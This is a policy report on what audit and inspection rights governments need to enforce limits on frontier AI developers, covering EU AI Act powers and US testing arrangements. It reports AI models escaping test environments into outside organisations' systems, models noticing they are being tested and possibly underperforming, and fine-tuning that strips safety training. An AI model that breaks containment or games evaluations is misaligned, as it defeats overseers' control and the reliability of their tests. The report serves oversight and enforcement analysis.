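# Government access to AI developers for enforcement: what audit and inspection rights would require

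## What direct access means and what it is meant to check

In AI regulation, direct access is a government's ability to examine an AI developer's models, code, records and staff instead of relying on what the developer reports. It is mainly an issue for frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments have begun to set limits, or boundaries, on what these companies may build or do. A boundary might cap the computation used to train a model, or forbid the release of a model that can do certain dangerous things.

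A regulator that sets a limit and relies on the developer's own reports cannot tell whether the developer is keeping within it or only reporting that it is. A report may be false, or it may be honest but wrong because the developer does not know what has happened. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research system, broke out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so even a candid report from OpenAI in those days would have omitted it.

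*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach behind California's 2025 law on frontier AI, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to check the companies' claims. To check those claims rather than just read them, regulators need access to the company itself. In the European Union, powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them took effect on 2 August 2026, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports.

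### Evaluation, audit and inspection

An evaluation tests a model by giving it tasks and measuring what it does. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. In an inspection, an inspector enters premises or computer systems under legal power to see them first-hand. Usage varies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "evaluation" to organisations as well as models. It uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim, such as a figure for training computation, is true.

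Developers test their own models and invite outside laboratories to test them too, as OpenAI did with early versions of GPT-5. Brundage and colleagues note that two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency both sets a classified threshold for cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It proposes appointing experts from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, while leaving the final decision to government agencies.

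Audits fall mostly to private firms. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledge is voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones because private firms can pay higher salaries and grow faster, and because spreading the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

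The state conducts inspections, and it can send its own staff or experts it appoints. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests routine inspections of developers and of the companies that rent them computing power. It also suggests challenge inspections, like those the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out when one country suspects another of a breach.

Embedded evaluation, a newer arrangement, blurs these lines. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued in November 2026 for an AI Office workshop, defines it as giving independent outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same access as the company's own highly privileged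 employees have, including access to its physical spaces and one-on-one conversations with staff. That is about as much access as any inspector would hope for, but the developer decides how much to grant, whereas it could not choose to narrow a legal power of inspection. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged the terms well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

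### What there is to inspect

Brundage and colleagues list more than two dozen kinds of information an auditor might ask for. For enforcement, most of them fall into eight categories.

- The model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever copies them has the model.
- The source code consists of the programs that train the model, serve it to users and guard it, among them the filters that block dangerous requests.
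- The training data is the material from which the model learned. Records of what the developer filtered out belong with it.
- Compute logs show which chips ran which job, and for how long.
- Internal test results include full transcripts and methods, which a published summary usually omits.
- Monitoring records hold what the developer's own systems noticed about its models in use, and what the company did about incidents.
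- Unreleased models are more numerous than outsiders tend to assume. A developer keeps saved versions from partway through training, research models, variants for particular customers and versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.
- Staff know how a written procedure works in practice. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors talk to everyone from the people who run a process to the board, and count casual conversation as a source.

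### Three levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by what it lets an outsider do, and this scheme is now the usual one.

Query access, often called black-box access, means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. If a developer says its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, a single reply containing a working attack proves the claim false. Harmless replies are much weaker evidence that the claim is true, since nobody can try every possible input. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the necessary minimum and as less risky than deeper access, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit. Outside regulators typically start with query access. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator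 who arrives after an incident can observe only the model's visible behaviour, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get deeper access.

Internal model access, or white-box access, means reading or changing a model's weights and internal activity, including by training the model further. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of a large language model. An auditor who repeats that procedure learns what the model can do without its safety training, and therefore what a thief or a determined customer could get it to do. Grey-box access reveals only some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

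Records access, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, covers code, logs, training data, internal test results and staff. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked. Testing a finished model may hint at such material, but inspectors with the dataset can see it directly and identify who allowed it in.

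These levels of access are not cumulative. Even full access to a model's weights does not let an auditor read the compute logs, and the logs alone are not enough to test the model. A regulator therefore has to ask which access each boundary requires.

### Matching access to the boundary

| Boundary | Evidence that would show a breach | Least access that yields it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training computation | Allocation logs, billing records and chip usage that add up to more than the cap | Records access, at the developer and at its cloud providers |
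| Ban on releasing a model above a capability threshold | Test scores above the threshold, from the same model that the developer releases or plans to release | Query access before release, with safeguards switched off; internal model access if the model may be hiding ability |
| Required safeguards in deployed products | Forbidden outputs from the live product, or settings and logs that show a safeguard switched off | Query access for a plain failure; records access for a gap that affects only some users or some hours |
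| Limits on internal use, such as automated AI research | Activity logs of AI systems inside the company, the computation assigned to them, and staff accounts of who does the work | Records access, including internal logs and interviews |
| Security of the weights | Excessive access permissions, unexplained copies or transfers, or a successful test break-in | Records access, with inspection of the systems that store the weights |

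A model's answers provide little or no evidence about three of the five boundaries. Much of the published debate about access concerns how deeply to test a model, which matters most for the capability threshold.

Inspectors can't check compliance with a cap on computation from a model's weights, because the weights don't record how many operations went into producing them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes an audit that would instead use a cloud provider's logs and bills to add up each customer's use in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. A customer could split its work among several providers, so the providers would need to share information.

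Showing a breach this way is easier than ruling one out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre operator shows that too few unverified chip operations remain for a violation. If the chips could have performed *C* operations in a period and inspectors have verified *V* of them, *C* − *V* must be smaller than the cap. For example, if a cluster could perform 10²⁷ operations in a quarter and inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 5 × 10²⁵ is too little to break a cap of 10²⁶ but enough to break one of 10²⁵. Two such quarters together would reach 10²⁶. Chips also repeat some operations during training to save memory, and a dishonest operator could hide forbidden work among these repeated operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips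 that sign a record of their own activity, which would at least make the logs harder to forge.

What inspectors must check depends on what the law caps. If it caps the computing power a company owns, rather than how much it uses for training, inspectors need only check that there are no large undeclared clusters, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out.

Query access is best suited to checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, provided the regulator queries the right version. When a public product refuses to help design a virus, the model may lack the ability, or its refusal training or filters may be blocking the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore include a version without refusal training and the option to turn off filters as forms of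 query access. Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. During a long evaluation, however, the developer may change the model before release, and the results would then describe a different model from the one released.

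Some models also detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose written reasoning included speculation that they were being tested, and expects more capable models to conceal this better. A model that behaves differently when tested could score below a threshold that it actually exceeds. This is the main reason the table adds internal model access to this row.

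Safeguards in a live product pose a different difficulty because the developer can change them without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of a looser filter, a new tool, and a different routing rule for some users or at some times of day. A regulator's test queries sample only one configuration at one moment. To check whether a safeguard was on for everyone all year, the regulator would need settings and logs, or perhaps tamper-resistant receipts from the hardware, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes.

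Outsiders often cannot query a system that a company uses only internally. The research system in the Hugging Face break-in had no public release, and an audit of OpenAI's products could have gone well without examining it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the error of examining a company's best-behaved system and assuming it represents the whole company. The Commission's list of possible access for embedded evaluators seems designed to prevent this error. It includes internal-only models, internal deployment logs, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. Interviews probably matter more for internal use than for anything else in the table, because a limit on automated AI research depends on how people and machines divide the work, which logs may capture poorly.

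Weight security is the clearest case for direct access. A company can defend its public service well while leaving the stored model weights less protected, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have lost AI research secrets to theft. A written security policy is weak evidence that the weights are secure. Inspectors get better evidence by checking who can open the files and testing whether a hired team of attackers can reach them, and both require access to the systems themselves.

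Direct access faces technical, legal and competitive obstacles. Access deep enough to settle such questions can also expose the model and the developer's secrets, which makes many developers hesitate, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). Unless a law compels access, a regulator needs the developer's consent to get more than a public product's answers, and such a law must fit within existing protections for trade secrets and against searches. Evaluators who work with several companies may carry one company's methods to another, as Charnock and colleagues warn, and a developer that alone bears the cost and delay of inspection is at a disadvantage against its rivals.

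## What European law allows and how it has been used

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets a regulator demand access to a frontier model without the developer's consent. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They apply to providers, meaning developers, of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, where about 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Until 2 August 2026, the office could only ask providers to cooperate.

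### From documents to fines

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, lets the Commission start by requesting the technical documentation that providers must keep, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That phrase seems broad enough to cover compute logs, records of training data and full transcripts of internal tests. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. Outside lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

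Article 91 has two weaknesses as a means of checking a developer. The first is that the company finds and selects the material it provides. The second is that the Commission can send the request only to the model's provider, so it can't use the article to get records from a cloud company, which it would need to check a cap on computation.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the AI Office to examine the model itself. After consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the office may evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must therefore request information first when it suspects an ordinary breach, but not when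 it suspects a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an API (the interface by which other software sends a model inputs) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing.

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request measures from a provider when it finds a problem, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright policy and the appointment of an EU representative, but the list leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To request mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission needs an Article 92 evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text attaches no such condition to taking the model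 off the market. If a provider offers commitments on systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

A provider that fails to give access for an evaluation can be fined as much as one that breaks the substantive rules. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, caps both fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower cap for refusing access or information, 1% or €7.5 million, but that figure does not appear in Article 101. It matches Article 99's cap for giving misleading information to national authorities and may have come from there.

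The maximum fine is the same for refusal as for a breach. If it were only a third as much for refusal, a provider with something serious to hide would do better to refuse. Even with equal maximums, a company might still prefer a fine for refusing to a proven breach and a withdrawn model. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that the limit for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

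### What access to a model can include

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, specifies the "appropriate technical means" that Article 92 leaves undefined. Under its Article 2, the Commission may ask for API access, internal access, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. This covers query access, most of what researchers mean by internal model access, and some records access. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, or more, whereas embedded evaluators need the company's consent for that much access.

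Each decision to request access must specify the tools, components and conditions, including a deadline. It can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (the number of answers in a given time). Without these minimums, a provider could technically comply by offering a very slow connection. If a set of tests needs 500,000 answers, evaluators would finish in about six days at one answer a second, but would need about 58 days at one every ten seconds.

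Providers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. This presumably covers filters and refusal training, although the regulation doesn't mention a version of the model without them. It also doesn't specify where evaluators would work with the weights, so the Commission would have to choose in each decision. Working with them on the company's own servers is much less risky than sending the Commission a copy.

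Some of this might not survive a legal challenge. An implementing regulation can specify how the Commission uses a power in the Act, but it can't create a new one. A provider facing a demand for its weights could point out that Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not weights. The Commission could reply that Article 92 grants access to the model, that the weights are the model, and that source code is only an example of the means. The Commission probably has the better argument, but it hasn't yet made it in court.

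### Switching off the provider's logs

The European Commission also gave itself the power to make a provider disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The Commission has good reason to want this, because a provider that can read the queries learns what the regulator suspects and how it tests. The provider could train the model on those queries, or adjust it before the next round, and later scores would be poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

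However, companies use logs to protect the weights. Security teams record who opened the weight files, from which account, and how much data left the servers, then look for unusual activity that could indicate theft. If the company stops recording during the Commission's sessions, an intruder who has taken over an evaluator's account, or a dishonest employee who knows the dates, could copy the weights with less chance of being noticed. After a leak, the company and the Commission might be unable to show whether it came through the evaluation. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect them against cyberattack, so a company that obeys one EU rule could break another.

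The conflict is mild when evaluators only send queries, because they never touch the weight files. A compromise is still possible with deeper access, because the Commission mainly needs to hide its prompts and the model's answers, while theft detection relies mostly on records of accounts, files and network traffic. A decision could switch off the recording of prompts and answers but keep the security records running, perhaps held by a third party that opens them only after an alarm. The words "to the extent necessary" support such a narrow order, but the regulation doesn't require one, nor does it require the Commission to keep a substitute log. The compromise also works less well when evaluators read the model's internal activity, because a record of which parts they read would reveal their method.

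### Experts, secrets and the right of reply

Outside experts may do much of the testing, and the European Commission's regulation tries to keep them independent of the companies. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- the expert's earlier evaluation work for the Commission;
- the expert's contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

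None of these disqualifies an expert automatically. A ban on recent contracts would be hard to apply, because the people who know frontier models best have often worked with the developers, as OpenAI's four outside assessors now do. The European Commission can choose experts through an open call or from the scientific panel, and it says most of the panel's members work in universities. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment. A provider may object to an expert's suitability, but the objection can end the appointment only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert is unsuitable.

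Article 5 of the regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it has carried out any evaluation. It can do so where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and a first look suggests an infringement. Keeping a model off the market does not restrict a developer that uses it only internally.

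Providers have more time to defend themselves in ordinary cases. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. That period applies only to this reply. The regulation sets no standard deadline for giving evaluators access to a model, so each access decision must set its own.

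Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file, which may contain a competitor's confidential material. The provider itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economic advisers and technical experts may see the full file, and they may not pass its contents to their client. Any of them who takes a job with the provider or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation must tell the Commission. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from this group.

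The Commission can require a company that claims secrecy to mark the secret passages, justify each one and supply a redacted version. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the company has a week to object. The Commission must then issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing anything. These rules protect secrets from rivals and the public, but they don't entitle a company to withhold material from the Commission because it is secret.

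The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. A request for documents or access restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in the Court of Justice. Most of the remaining rules cover matters such as electronic signatures and registered mail, but Article 14 lets the Commission set the method and duration when a provider shares information in real time through an API. A continuous feed of incident records, for example, would be closer to permanent supervision than to a single test. The regulation doesn't specify what information such a feed could include.

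### No right to enter premises for models

In a case about a general-purpose model, neither the Act nor the implementing regulation gives officials a right to enter the provider's premises. Officials also can't seal a room, search for records the company hasn't produced, or require employees to answer questions in person. Access to the hosting infrastructure comes closest to a search, since officials with an account on those servers might come across logs the company didn't volunteer, but they may ask for that access only to evaluate the model.

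In July 2026, the EU created powers to inspect AI systems rather than models. Under the Act, a system is the product and a model is what it runs on, so ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation left Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 unchanged and added Articles 75a to 75d. It also made the AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and for systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

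The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* sets out the new powers, which let AI Office officials enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's authorisation. The judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. While governments were still negotiating the text, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared these powers to those in competition law, where EU courts have long limited inspectors.

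The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, already gave the Commission similar powers. Article 69 lets inspectors enter the premises of very large platforms and search engines, copy records, seal rooms and demand explanations of algorithms and IT systems. Article 72 also lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms.

| Power of the Commission | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under Article 75a | Very large platforms under the Digital Services Act |
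|---|---|---|---|
| Request documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the technology | APIs, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure | Access to the system, with explanations | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| Question staff on site | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine for refusing access or inspection | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of turnover |
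| Daily payments until the company complies | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The AI Act therefore punishes refusal more heavily than the Digital Services Act does, but it lets officials demand less from model providers. The lack of daily penalty payments could also matter. At 5% of average daily turnover, such payments would exceed 3% of annual turnover after 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05) and keep growing, whereas a provider that refuses access to a model can calculate its maximum fine in advance. Article 101 authorises only fines, but it mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set amounts, so the drafters may have meant to include them.

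The AI Office might be able to investigate a model through a product built on it. If it suspected that ChatGPT broke the Act's rules for AI systems, it could inspect an OpenAI office in the EU. Article 75a allows it to use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Act, which presumably include enforcing the rules on models. A court might object if the product were only a pretext for investigating the model.

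Geography is probably the bigger obstacle. The power covers premises "located in the Union", and the leading American developers do most of their research elsewhere. Inspectors at a European office would be more likely to meet lawyers and sales staff than the people who train the models. Article 75a also allows remote inspections, which could help inspectors review records but could do much less to show them how a laboratory works.

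### The first requests

The AI Office began by asking for documents. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent these providers formal requests on 24 August 2026. Those whose models pose systemic risk also received questions on Article 55. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a provider that took the title as permission not to answer would be taking a risk.

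Two incidents from the summer then gave the office something specific to investigate. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Five days earlier, she had told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out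 of.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for further information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that newer frontier models are harder to monitor.

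A written answer can settle only some of this. To find incidents that a company has missed, as OpenAI at first missed the July intrusion, a regulator would have to check the monitoring records itself. METR, an independent evaluator, looked into the OpenAI incident with the company's agreement rather than under the Act.

### Whether the Act reaches models still in research

Before it can fine either company over the break-ins, the Commission has to show that the Act applies to them. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers "placing on the market" general-purpose AI models in the EU. It excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Both break-ins happened during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers have argued this puts them outside the Act. On that reading, the Act regulates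 the models a company puts on the market, while other laws, such as those against hacking, cover accidents during testing.

People familiar with the Commission's plans, however, told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The mention of development would be nearly pointless if the duty began only on release. The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists loss of human control over AI among the risks that these duties address.

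A weaker argument relies on an exception in Article 2, under which the research exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a live platform is operating in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly resembles that.

The answer may depend on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell frontier models in the EU, so they already have duties under the Act. If a model involved in a break-in was on the market at the time, the exclusion for pre-market testing shouldn't cover it. If the model was released later, the Commission could argue that the provider's risk assessment should have addressed the escape. The lawyers' case is strongest for a research system that never becomes a product, and the unreleased OpenAI model may turn out to be one. Even then, the Commission might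 argue that the escape is evidence about the company's commercial models, because the company contains and monitors them in the same way.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission also could not demand access to a model before its release, when a regulator would most want to test it, and the Act would be a poor basis for limiting what developers do with AI inside their own companies.

### Proceedings planned, access not yet demanded

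On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers. So four months after gaining the power to demand access under Article 92, the Commission had apparently not used it on either company.

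Opening formal proceedings wouldn't change that, because they lead towards a fine and the Commission can evaluate a model with or without them. If it finds the companies' answers insufficient, it can evaluate their models to assess compliance. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, and an alert from the panel would strengthen the case for an evaluation on grounds of systemic risk. The Commission also has a tactical reason to evaluate, since it must do so before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk.

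Even so, access to the models might not help much in investigating the break-ins. Tests in December can show whether a model still tends to attack outside systems, but they can't establish what an earlier version did in July or who at the company knew about it. To find that out, the Commission would want the transcripts, the test environment's logs and the engineers' accounts. It can request the records and written answers, but it can't force the engineers to give interviews.

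Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell have urged the Commission to go further in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, calling for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about compute use and test results. Experience with the Digital Services Act suggests that enforcement will take time. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but, as Christoph notes, none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. At that pace, a first fine over the break-ins would come no earlier than the end of 2027.

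## Agreements, bills and state powers in the United States, Britain and China

The arrangement in the United States is nearly the reverse of Europe's. Congress has given officials no specific right to examine frontier models, but they have examined many with the developers' agreement.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that remain unreleased.

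Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can also test models in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and experts from other agencies can take part.

The announcement does not mention compute logs, training data, source code or interviews with staff. The agreements could therefore help enforce a capability threshold, but they would be little use for checking a cap on computation or a limit on internal use. The announcement also mentions no duty to take part and no consequence if a model does badly. It presents voluntary improvements as the expected result of testing, so the developer decides whether to fix a problem, delay the release or do neither.

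The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the two older agreements did not provide for public reporting of results or include every frontier company. Meta, for instance, was still not among the five in May. The government has since renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, which suggests that the terms can change with an administration's priorities.

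The 40 evaluations are good evidence that companies will let a government test unreleased models with the safeguards off. But a company that had broken a rule could decline the test, so the evaluations are weak evidence of what such a company would do.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. It has four steps:

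1. Agencies create a classified benchmark of cyber capability and a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are above the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
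4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when a federal agency sets a standard.

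Thirty days is also the maximum length of the review. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, reports that negotiations cut it from 90 days. A full 30 days would still be about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The review period runs up to the release to trusted partners, and the public release may come later.

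The order promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property, and to guard against cyberattacks and dishonest insiders. But its final section says it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer seeking a remedy for a leak would need a separate contract or another law. Ropes & Gray advises companies to study the terms before they opt in. The Congressional Research Service says a government store of sensitive model details could itself attract attackers.

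Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The government can still restrict a model under a different law, and it did so ten days later.

### The June restrictions

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, describes the measure as a directive to deny foreign nationals access. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, and the public lost access to both models. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned.

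On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited release and that it had told the government who the partners were. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default". Also on 26 June, Anthropic said it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to a few government-approved organisations. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July.

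These episodes show that a government can get a developer's cooperation without a right of inspection. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and US export law lets the Commerce Department demand records when it enforces them. But accounts of the June episodes describe negotiations over security and access rather than inspections. The companies cooperated because they wanted to sell their models, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

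This kind of leverage is a poor substitute for inspection when a government wants to enforce a boundary. It works best when a model is about to be released, so it has much less effect on a company that uses a model only internally. It also gives officials no reliable way to check what a company tells them in the negotiations. It can also do harm abroad. Kerry argues that the Anthropic restrictions drove allies to seek alternatives to American AI.

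### A framework nobody outside can read

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that agencies finished the order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went through it in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from this preview. Forlini's sources described the document as a draft, but an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* called it final. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covers.

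Critics on the left and the right call the result licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, without explicit authority from Congress. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes a similar view of the order and treats the June restrictions as confirmation. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies.

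The administration's order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and disclaims any licensing requirement. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that declines the review breaks no rule in the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* accepts that the order rules out a licensing agency, but notes that it also creates the benchmark a mandatory system would need.

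The critics seem right about June, when two leading developers could not release their models widely until the government was satisfied. It is less clear that this has become a general system, since Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July and Forlini reports no restriction on its release. The secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Under a published licensing rule, companies would at least know what access they must give and could challenge a refusal in court.

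The Center for American Progress does not object to the government having such power. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

### The FRONTIER Act

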